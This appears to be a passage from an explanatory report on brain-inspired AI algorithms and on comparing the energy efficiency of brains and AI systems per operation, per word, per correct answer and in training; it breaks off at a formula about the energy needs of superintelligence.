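AI researchers have borrowed from animal brains with great success. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the view. Kunihiko Fukushima used this idea in an artificial network in 1980, and similar networks transformed image recognition in 2012, although nobody had mapped or emulated a cat's brain.

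The best-known algorithm from a fly is a method of similarity search, which Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha published in 2017. Suppose you want to search a website's ten million photographs for the ones most like a new photograph. Comparing it with all of them would be slow. A faster way is to give every photograph a short tag, so that similar photographs tend to get similar tags, and then look only at photographs with matching tags. A common way to make a tag is to add up the numbers that describe a photograph several times, with different random weights each time, which gives a much shorter list of numbers.

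A fly has to solve a similar problem when it meets an odour and must decide whether it resembles one it has learned about. Its brain does so in three steps:

1. About 50 types of smell-sensing neuron respond to the odour, and the brain adjusts their signals so that a strong smell and a weak one produce similar patterns.
2. These signals spread to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up roughly six of them, chosen more or less at random.
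3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but about 5% of the Kenyon cells. The cells that remain active serve as the odour's tag.

The fly therefore expands the information before making the tag, whereas the usual method compresses it. The fly's method also needs less arithmetic for each cell, because a Kenyon cell adds up a few inputs instead of multiplying all of them by weights. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the fly's method on three standard datasets, including images of handwritten digits. It found the most similar items more accurately than the usual method with tags of the same length, and its advantage was greatest with short tags.

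Other researchers have developed the idea further. In 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues used a related circuit to judge whether an item is new. In 2021, Yuchen Liang and colleagues trained a network modelled on the mushroom body to represent the meanings of words. It performed about as well as some older methods with much less computation. In 2023, Yang Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha used the fly's sparse tags to reduce catastrophic forgetting, which Javed regards as an obstacle to continual learning. If each memory uses only a few cells, and learning changes only the synapses of those cells, a new memory is less likely to damage an old one. They tested this on fairly small image collections. The developers of leading language models have not adopted it, as far as outsiders can tell, and large similarity-search systems also mostly use other methods.

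These results are useful but modest, and none of them required a simulated fly. Dasgupta's algorithm appeared seven years before the complete connectome and was based on what biologists already knew about one circuit. A simulation might even have misled researchers. In Minnick and colleagues' uncorrected model, an odour activated most of the Kenyon cells, so anyone who copied it would have missed the sparse tags that make the algorithm work.

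The nematode has also inspired algorithms. In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues built a network that kept a car in its lane. A conventional network first processed the camera images, then a control section of only 19 neurons, arranged in layers like some of the worm's circuits, steered the car. Lechner and Hasani later helped found Liquid AI, a company that sells language models, though its recent models draw more on standard AI components than on the worm.

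### Reading digits with a simulated fly

A fly's whole brain could also be used as a ready-made network. Ye came close to trying this when testing the male fly's connectome on a single chip. Ye shrank images of handwritten digits to 16 by 16 pixels and fed them to 3,335 of the simulated fly's visual neurons. Ye kept the fly's own connections fixed and trained only a linear readout, which scores each digit using a weighted sum of the activity of 554 chosen neurons. The highest-scoring digit was correct for 86.9% of 10,000 test images.

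A linear classifier can do at least as well without the simulated fly brain, so this result doesn't show that the fly brain learned to read numbers. When Yann LeCun and colleagues applied one directly to the pixels in 1998, it was right 88% of the time, and current training methods usually reach about 92%. The comparison is not exact, because those results are for the original 28 by 28 pixel images and Ye gives no result for the shrunken pixels alone. Still, sending the images through 166,700 simulated neurons probably made the digits harder to recognise.

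Ye also tried a cruder way of storing each neuron's state, which removed 62.6% of the spikes. The simulation's overall activity then bore little resemblance to the original (a correlation of 0.41 at best), but its digit score rose slightly to 87.8%. Ye had tuned this version for accuracy on 200 training images, which may explain the increase. Either way, researchers can't use the digit score to tell a good simulation of a fly from a badly damaged one.

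Ye was testing hardware, so this is not a criticism. Ye used the digits to give the chip realistic work and to check whether compressing the neurons changed the answers. With the compression method Ye chose, all 10,000 answers stayed the same. To find out whether the fly's wiring helps with such a task, researchers would need to compare its results with those from a rewired control, as Jin and colleagues did for walking, and with those from the plain pixels.

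### What a perfect fly would achieve

Under a standard that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, the activity of a perfect fly emulation would differ from a living fly's by no more than the living fly's own activity varies when the same thing happens twice.

Simulating a small brain would not be a prerequisite for AGI in general, because AI developers can continue to improve their systems without it. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics, for example, did not depend on a simulated fly brain. But anyone trying to reach AGI by copying a human brain would in practice need to simulate a smaller one first. They could in theory start with a human brain, but they would have no good way to find their mistakes, and few investors would fund a human emulation by a team that could not emulate a fly.

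A perfect simulation of a fly would be weak evidence that AGI was near. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and researchers can breed flies by the thousand and switch their neurons on and off at will, which they can't do with people. But the simulation would help to settle how much detail an emulation needs. If simple neurons with the right settings were enough, human emulation would look much closer, because existing computers might be able to run it. If the simulation had to include the movements of individual molecules, human emulation would be far beyond any computer now in prospect.

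A perfect simulated fly would be most valuable for what researchers could learn from it. They could silence any neuron, replay the same second of the fly's life, and see exactly what changed, which they can't do with a living animal. They might discover how such a small brain learns about a smell after only a few experiences, or how it controls flight. But they would still have to work out the explanation themselves. AI developers can already inspect and alter every parameter of their language models, yet they understand only part of how those models work.

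## The energy a brain and a machine use while working

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip draws several hundred. Watts measure how fast something uses energy, so these figures alone don't show which is more efficient. A chip that uses thirty times the power is more efficient if it does a hundred times the work in the same period. A fair comparison therefore has to measure the energy used per unit of work. Researchers have tried single operations, words and correct answers as the unit, and the result depends on which they choose.

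All these comparisons cover only running energy, the energy a brain or machine uses to do a task it can already do. They leave out the energy used to train the model or raise the person.

### Where the brain's 20 watts go

The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy but makes up about 2% of an adult's weight. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) puts the brain's share of energy closer to 50% in infants. Cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Neurons use much of their ATP to pump out sodium. A resting neuron keeps most sodium ions outside, which helps maintain the voltage it needs for signalling. When it receives a signal or fires a spike, channels open and sodium flows in. The neuron then uses one ATP molecule to pump out every three sodium ions.

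Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used measurements of ion flows in rodents to estimate how much energy each part of signalling takes, and concluded that spikes take the most. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the estimate. The earlier calculation had assumed, based on the giant axon of a squid, that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs. In the main neurons of the mammalian cortex, the figure is only about 1.24 times.

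| Share of signalling energy | Grey matter, 2001 estimate | Cerebral cortex, 2012 estimate | Cerebellar cortex, 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to signals at synapses | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Releasing and recycling neurotransmitters | 3% (recycling only) | 9% | 7% |

These percentages leave out upkeep, such as replacing worn-out proteins. Upkeep accounts for about a quarter of the energy used in rodent grey matter, and perhaps half in the brain as a whole. Even with upkeep included, Howarth and colleagues can explain only 54 to 82% of the energy that rat grey matter uses.

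Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the energy differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They counted the work a neuron does to combine its inputs as computation, and spikes and the other costs of carrying the result elsewhere as communication. According to the preprint of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, computation in the human cortex takes 0.1 watts and long-distance communication takes 3.5. The rest of the 20 watts includes energy used by other parts of the brain and heat lost in making ATP.

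This is hard to reconcile with the rodent budget, in which half of the signalling energy is used to respond to inputs. Part of the difference may come from firing rates. Howarth and colleagues assumed four spikes a second for each neuron, which is probably too high for a human brain. Part of it must come from how each team distinguishes computing from communicating, so the factor of 35 depends on a definition as well as on measurements.

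### How researchers give a brain a FLOP/s figure

Comparing the energy a brain and a chip use per operation requires a FLOP/s figure for the brain. That figure can only be an estimate of the computing power that could replace the brain. The most thorough attempt is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a person can, given the right software. This takes less computing power than emulating a particular brain, so most of his estimates are far lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's.

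He gave the most weight to estimating how much arithmetic it would take to model the signals between neurons. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the calculation. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second in total. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate the effect of each arrival, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated:

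(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP each) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A computer would also have to work out when each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires. Carlsmith thinks this would take between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He expects the computation for learning to fit within that range too, and slower chemical signals to add little.

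Carlsmith's other main approach was to scale up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and biologists now know that it does much more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith understandably gave less weight to these estimates, which differ by up to a factor of 100 million even though they start from the same small piece of tissue.

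He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that the task would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. He compared his method to studying a steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build a brick one. Such an estimate may be reliable even if a smaller number would also work.

### Operations per joule

Dividing these figures by 20 watts gives the brain's operations per joule. The machine figures below come from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026).

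| | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, if equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, if equivalent to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| El Capitan supercomputer, precise scientific arithmetic | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 16-bit numbers, peak | 4 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 4-bit numbers, peak | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Sharma's assumption for AI chips in real use | 10¹² |

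Sharma concludes that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude (about 30 to 3,000 times) more efficient than AI hardware. His table implies slightly more, 50 to 5,000 times. This result depends on his choice of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, which leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would be only half as efficient as the chips. Sharma also assumed his figure for the chips rather than measuring it. He set it well below the peak because real programs spend time and energy moving data.

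The precision of the numbers matters almost as much. A chip can do far more operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, than with 16-bit ones. Many language models can run at low precision with little loss of quality. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) cites an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information, so low-precision arithmetic is arguably the fairer comparison. At its peak with 4-bit numbers, the B200 would roughly equal a brain that does the work of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

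Olin-Ammentorp avoids part of the problem by counting synaptic events directly and treating each as one operation. At an average of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion of these operations per joule. He compared this with a survey of 170 AI chips. Most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to that figure or exceeded it. If recent trends continue, he expects that a digital multiplication will use no more energy than a synaptic event within about ten years.

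By his count, one synaptic event uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* estimates that a chip uses less than that, about 0.02 picojoules, to add two 32-bit numbers. But fetching those numbers from memory can take 1,300 picojoules, about 64,000 times as much as adding them. A synapse stores its strength in the same place it uses it, so it doesn't have to fetch it. The brain's advantage over a chip therefore seems to come more from not having to move stored information than from efficient calculation.

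The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as an operation. Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper might take a minute, and their brain would use 1,200 joules in that time. At Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule, a chip uses a trillionth of a joule for the same multiplication. The brain looks efficient per operation only because we count all the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate it, and imitation can take much more work than the original task. A computer simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would have to do far more arithmetic than the calculator does. Carlsmith recognises that his main method could overestimate the power of ordinary computers for this reason, and it may overestimate the brain's too.

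### How close a brain comes to the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum for some kinds of computation. Suppose a memory cell contains either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it contained. Nothing in the cell now shows which value it had. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that losing this information must release heat into the surroundings, and that the amount for each erased bit is at least:

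minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computation that never erased anything could in theory use less, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith used this limit to set an upper bound on the brain's computing power. If each FLOP's worth of work in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the work of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He didn't consider the argument airtight, and its weak point is the assumption about erasures, since nobody knows how many bits the brain erases for each FLOP's worth of work.

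Brains seem to use far more energy than the physical minimum. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a synaptic event uses between 10 million and 100 million times the minimum for one bit. Levy and Calvert likewise found that computation in a neuron uses about 100 million times more energy than the physical ideal. *Brain activity and cognition* cites research on blowflies in which one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 17 million times the minimum. The article equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, but that many molecules would release only about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so one of its figures must be wrong. Even the lower energy figure is about 300,000 times the minimum.

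Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is nevertheless nearly as energy-efficient as is practically possible. He thought the bare Landauer limit was the wrong standard for three reasons. A device that erased bits at the limit would be slow and make constant mistakes. A synapse does something more like a multiplication than the erasure of a single bit. And most of the brain's energy goes on sending signals, which he argued must take about *kT* of energy for every nanometre a bit travels along an ordinary wire, or roughly 4 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per millimetre.

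Cannell's critics focused on the wires. They replied that no law of physics sets the cost at *kT* per nanometre, because the energy a signal loses depends on the wire's material and thickness and on how the signal is sent. One critic estimated that an ordinary network cable, including the electronics at each end, uses around 1 femtojoule per millimetre, which is below the minimum Cannell claimed.

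The critics seem to be right that Cannell's figure is not a physical limit. But a network cable is thousands of times thicker than a typical axon, and billions of them would not fit in a skull. So Cannell may still be right that evolution could not have done much better with thin, wet, slow fibres in so small a space. The brain would then be efficient for its materials, but engineers might still do better with different ones.

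### Energy per word

Counting words avoids the need to decide what an operation is, because people and language models both produce them. Olin-Ammentorp takes 200 words a minute as a typical speed of conversation, which gives:

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Most people speak at between 100 and 300 words a minute, so the range is about 4 to 12 joules per word. He compared this with published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

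A wider range of estimates makes the result less clear. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the energy a model uses to produce each token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, or 0.36 to 7.2 joules, depending on the model's size. At two tokens per word, that is 0.7 to 14 joules per word, with the brain's 6 joules near the middle. Two tokens per word is probably too many for English. Litowitz and colleagues use 0.75 words per token, which would reduce the range to between 0.5 and 10 joules per word.

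They also compare a token with the Landauer limit. They estimate that a token carries about 12 bits and uses 1.8 joules, roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum for erasing 12 bits. Speech is no closer to the limit. At two tokens per word, a spoken word carries 24 bits and uses 6 joules, about 8 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum. The brain is much further from the limit per word than per synaptic event because saying one word takes tens of trillions of synaptic events.

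### Sharing a machine between users

A language model's energy per word depends heavily on how many people are using it. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes a lot of energy. If it is answering many users at once, it can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each user. This is called batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes its effect with a simple formula:

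energy per token = *m* + *k* / *b*

Here *b* is the number of users in the batch, *m* is the energy the chip uses for each user's token, and *k* is the energy it uses once for the whole batch. If *m* is 1 joule and *k* is 30 joules, each token takes 31 joules with one user, 4 with ten users and 1.3 with a hundred. Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token, so companies can't increase them indefinitely.

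Models use much more energy per token when they answer one request at a time than when their chips are kept busy. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the energy used by 86 models whose parameters anyone can download. In most tests they kept the chips as busy as possible, and one model with 235 billion parameters then used roughly 3 joules per token. At two tokens per word, this is about 6 joules per word, the same as a person uses. They also tested seven set-ups on an eight-chip server that answered one request at a time. Each token then took 6.6 times as much energy on average, and between 9.8 and 33 joules. At 33 joules per token, a word takes 66 joules, eleven times as much as a brain uses.

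A brain can't divide its energy use among many conversations in this way, because a person can hold only one at a time. Whether batching is a fair advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company with millions of customers can always fill its batches, so the lower figure is the right one for estimating its electricity bill. A household robot that runs its own model would have only one user, so the brain would probably be more efficient.

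Software and hardware also affect how much energy a machine uses. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes judging AI services by their energy use per token, collects measurements of models with about 65 billion parameters. Storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers reduced the energy from about 3.5 to 1.2 joules per token. Yang and Armour found that the same models used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy on other hardware as on their reference chip. Because these differences are so large, a twofold advantage for either the brain or the machine means little.

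### When the model reasons first

Many models now produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see most of it. Generating each hidden token uses energy but doesn't make the answer longer.

Suppose someone asks a question that takes 200 words to answer. A person who answers aloud in one minute uses 1,200 joules of brain energy. A model that needs 400 tokens at 1.8 joules each uses less, 720 joules. But if it first writes 5,000 hidden tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 9,720 joules, about eight times the person's. The model uses more energy than the person once it writes at least 267 hidden tokens.

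Yang and Armour measured the effect in 44 comparisons, each running one model with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average, which would turn the 720 joules above into about 2,700. It improved the average score on their tests by a median of 4.5 percentage points, but in eight of the 44 cases the score fell, often because the model reached its token limit before it had finished. In runs with very high token limits, tokens at the end of a long chain took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as those at the beginning, partly because the chip had to store more text for each user and could serve fewer users at once.

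However, people also think before they speak. If the person in the example considered the question silently for ten minutes, their brain would use 13,200 joules, more than the model with its 5,000 hidden tokens. Counting the reasoning for only one of them would be misleading. In quick conversation, a person and a model that doesn't reason first use roughly the same amount of energy. For harder questions, which one uses more depends on how long each spends reasoning.

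### What else to count

While a person talks, their brain also keeps the body upright, controls breathing, and processes everything they see and hear. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of this because a person can't switch it off. One could instead count only the extra energy that talking requires. Brain-imaging research by Marcus Raichle and others suggests that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. An extra 5% would be 1 watt, or 0.3 joules per word, which is less than almost any language model uses.

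But a brain can't work without a body, and an adult's whole body uses about 100 watts. A brain also uses energy when the person isn't speaking. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that people say about 16,000 words a day. If we divide a whole day of brain energy among those words, each one takes 108 joules, although this overstates the energy used for speech because people do much else during the day.

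Chips need support as well. Yang and Armour measured only the energy used by the chips themselves. They note that Google's measurements of its own AI services give a total about 1.7 times as high, once the company includes the rest of the computer, idle machines and the cooling of the building. The table assumes two tokens per word:

| What the figure includes | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Brain, extra energy for speaking only | up to 0.3 |
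| Brain, while speaking | 6 |
| Whole body, while speaking | 30 |
| Brain, whole day divided by words spoken | 108 |
| 235-billion-parameter model, chips only, many users | 6 |
| The same model with Google's overhead | 10 |
| 70-billion-parameter model, chips only, one user | 66 |

The figures for a brain differ by a factor of more than 300, although they all start from the same 20 watts. Either side can be made to look more efficient by choosing which rows to compare, such as the first and the last. The fairest comparisons count similar things. A speaking brain and a busy chip each use about 6 joules a word. With the body and the data centre included, the person uses 30 joules a word and the model uses 10.

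### Energy per correct answer

A small model can produce nonsense using very little energy, so *Position* argues that energy figures per token mean little unless quality is held constant. Yang and Armour's results support this. One model with its reasoning switched on used 27 times as much energy as another without reasoning, but scored slightly lower.

It is better to compare the energy used per correct answer, on questions that both people and machines attempt. Yang and Armour tested their models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The set-ups that got at least 80% of the answers right used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer.

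The contest gives students three hours for 15 problems, so we can estimate their energy per correct answer too. A brain uses 60 watt-hours in three hours. A student who gets 12 answers right, or 80%, uses 5 watt-hours for each, which is more than the most efficient model but a tenth as much as the least efficient. If we count the student's whole body and add Google's overhead to the models, the student uses 25 watt-hours per correct answer and the models use between 2.6 and 85. Most contestants get far fewer than 12 right, so they use more energy per correct answer.

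On this task, the most efficient of the accurate downloadable models already use less energy than a very good student. The least efficient use ten times as much as the student's brain, or more than three times as much when the student's body and the data centre are included. Yang and Armour could not measure models with more than 400 billion parameters or those that companies offer only as an online service, which include many of the strongest. School mathematics also suits language models unusually well. Each answer is a whole number that a program can check, so developers can easily train models on similar problems.

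The same calculation is impossible for tasks that only a brain or only a machine can do. A squirrel's brain uses 0.17 watts while the squirrel judges a leap to an unfamiliar branch, but no machine can yet do this reliably enough for its energy use to be compared.

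## What the brain's efficiency implies for scaling AI

Learning an ability can take far more energy than using it. When an interviewer at a summit in India in February 2026 asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about AI's electricity needs, he replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He said a person needs 20 years of food before they get smart, and also depends on the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

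In *Sam Altman compares AI energy use to the cost of "training" humans*, Thubron quotes Altman as saying that the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses. Altman thinks AI has "probably" caught up by that measure. He had said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute. If that figure is right, ChatGPT used less energy than a brain on any question that would take a person longer than that. But the figure comes from OpenAI itself and predates GPT-5.

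Altman's "fair" comparison leaves out both a person's upbringing and the model's training, although TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* objects that he counts the upbringing but not the training. Leaving out both is consistent, but it doesn't address concerns about the energy used in training.

### Twenty years of food and one training run

A brain running on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years. A whole body averaging 100 watts uses 17.5 MWh, though this is a little high because small children use less.

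The figure for a leading AI model is much less certain. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers have not disclosed the training energy of several recent models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI did this for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It started from an estimated 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each:

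246 million hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The 2.03 accounts for the other equipment in the building, the 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and the 0.75 for chips drawing less than their maximum power on average. The chip-hour count is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

The table compares this estimate with the energy used to raise people to age 20. Its last row uses Epoch AI's figures for US energy consumption and population, so it includes heating, transport and industry.

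| What is counted | Energy per person over 20 years | People raised for the energy of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| An American's share of national energy use | 1,620 MWh | 190 |

Smaller models take much less energy to train. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model from the Swiss AI initiative, puts the training of the model's predecessor at roughly 5 GWh, enough for the bodies of about 290 people. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy used in 25 years of a human life with that used to train a model of 10 billion parameters.

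These figures leave out most of the computing used to develop a model. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. The rest goes to experiments, failures and unreleased models. The Swiss project fits this pattern, as its main logged training runs for version 1.5 used 1.1 GWh, out of about 5 GWh for all its allocated computing time. If xAI's proportions were similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh.

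### Users, ancestors and meals

A company can copy a trained model without training it again, whereas teaching a second surgeon takes nearly as long as teaching the first. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Divided among that many people, the energy used to train Grok 4 would be 310 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than 16 hours.

We can spread the energy of a person's upbringing over their work in the same way. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so upbringing adds 219 watt-hours to each hour of work, more than twice what the body uses in that hour. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A person uses that much in about seven seconds of work, counting both the body's energy and the upbringing.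 At least for a popular model, the number of answers that share the training energy therefore matters more than the size of the training run. A model uses much more training energy per answer if few people use it or its developer replaces it after a few months.

Altman's point about evolution is harder to use. If 100 billion people lived for 30 years each on 100 watts, they used as much energy as about 8 million training runs like Grok 4's. Counting that energy seems reasonable if pretraining does for a model what evolution did for us, as Karpathy suggests. But anyone who adds it to the human total should also add it to the model's, because language models depend on the results of human evolution too, having learned from text that those people and their descendants wrote.

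The simpler objection, about food, is that people eat whether or not anyone asks them a question, and parents don't raise children to obtain answers. If a company replaces an accountant with a model, the accountant still eats, so the model's electricity adds to the world's energy use. Altman's comparison therefore does little to answer concerns about power stations and emissions. It is more relevant to how efficiently brains and machines learn. The difference there between 17.5 MWh and 310 GWh is real, even if a model also learns far more facts than any one person.

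Some people infer from the brain's efficiency that AI could use far less energy than it does. Others infer that energy will run out before AI becomes generally intelligent, or that researchers are using the wrong methods.

### Whether silicon could match the brain

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts. It doesn't show that a silicon chip could do the same, or that 20 watts is the minimum. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) replies to an argument that AI would need too much energy. He treats the brain as merely a proof that such efficient systems exist, and expects that other systems might do the same mental tasks with much less energy. For example, a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds.

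Memory is one obstacle for silicon. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of a human brain store between 59 and 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 AI chips he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. Nobody knows whether a generally intelligent machine would need so much memory. If it did, it would have to spread its parameters over many chips and use energy to move data between them.

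Another obstacle is economic. Brains save energy by using a vast number of slow parts. Engineers can also save energy by running chips more slowly, but they would need more chips to do the same work. Olin-Ammentorp points out that processors are expensive and have to pay for themselves through high output. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in total. At its assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have accounted for $25 million to $62 million of that, or 5 to 13%. A company with costs like these has a much stronger reason to keep its chips busy than to halve its electricity bill.

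### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips, such as the Loihi 2 chips that ran the fly simulation, copy some of what makes the brain efficient. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) think AI could benefit from other brain features, such as neurons that differ from one another and synapses that change over fractions of a second. They make a case for research but don't report a language model that runs on any of these principles.

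Other groups have run small language models on brain-inspired chips. In 2024, IBM ran a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 cards containing its NorthPole chip, which keeps all the model's parameters in memory beside the processing circuits. IBM reported that this system was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding graphics chip in the comparison. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters for Loihi 2. Their preliminary results suggested that the adapted model would use half as much energy as a conventional model on a small graphics chip.

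These results are promising for devices that need quick answers for one user, since graphics chips are inefficient when they can't answer many people at once. They are less relevant to data centres, where chips can serve many users together. The models are also small. At 3 billion parameters for every 16 cards, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 2,000 cards. The results also apply only to running finished models, and developers still train their leading models on conventional AI chips.

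### What happens to the savings

Conventional chips have become much more efficient without imitating neurons. Sandberg's figures for the Titan X, a 2015 Nvidia chip, imply about 25 billion FLOP per joule. Sharma gives a peak of 4 trillion for the 2024 B200, a 160-fold improvement in nine years, or a doubling every 15 months. Part of the improvement came from using less precise numbers, and the B200 figure assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Developers can't repeat these savings indefinitely, because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

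Newer chips also draw more power. Sharma puts Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as the B200, so some of its extra speed comes from using more electricity. But it can also read its memory nearly three times as fast, which reduces the time and energy lost waiting for data.

Improvements in software are at least as important, but harder to express in joules. Litowitz and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of using a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024, or about tenfold a year. Energy use probably fell by less than this 1,000-fold drop in price. Better chips, lower precision, more efficient software and smaller models reduce both energy use and price, but competition between companies reduces only the price.

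So far, developers have used these savings to build and run larger models. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, even though training a model of any given ability has become cheaper. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) treats this as a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. Litowitz and colleagues compare it to coal use in nineteenth-century Britain, where James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work. This made steam worthwhile in more industries, and the country burned more coal.

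The comparison is reasonable, but rising energy use doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise. Litowitz and colleagues say that demand rose sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, but demand was already growing quickly. Models were also becoming more useful, so people might have used them more even at the old price. Either way, a chip as efficient as a brain would not necessarily reduce AI's electricity use, because a company that could run a thousand times as many models on the same power might well find uses for them.

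### Whether energy will run out before AGI

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half the power humanity used at the time. He put the brain's power use at about 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. This would take 40 doublings, or 120 years at one doubling every three years.

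Sandberg replied to Krauss that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would reduce the 120 years to about 63. More importantly, he calculated that 10 terawatts would power about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on the average computer of the time, more than most estimates of what a brain does. He wrote that anyone who starts by assuming a number of operations for the brain can get whatever energy requirement they want.

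Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, made a similar argument about a system far more intelligent than people. They call their formula the Erasi equation:

power needed = (power of one brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

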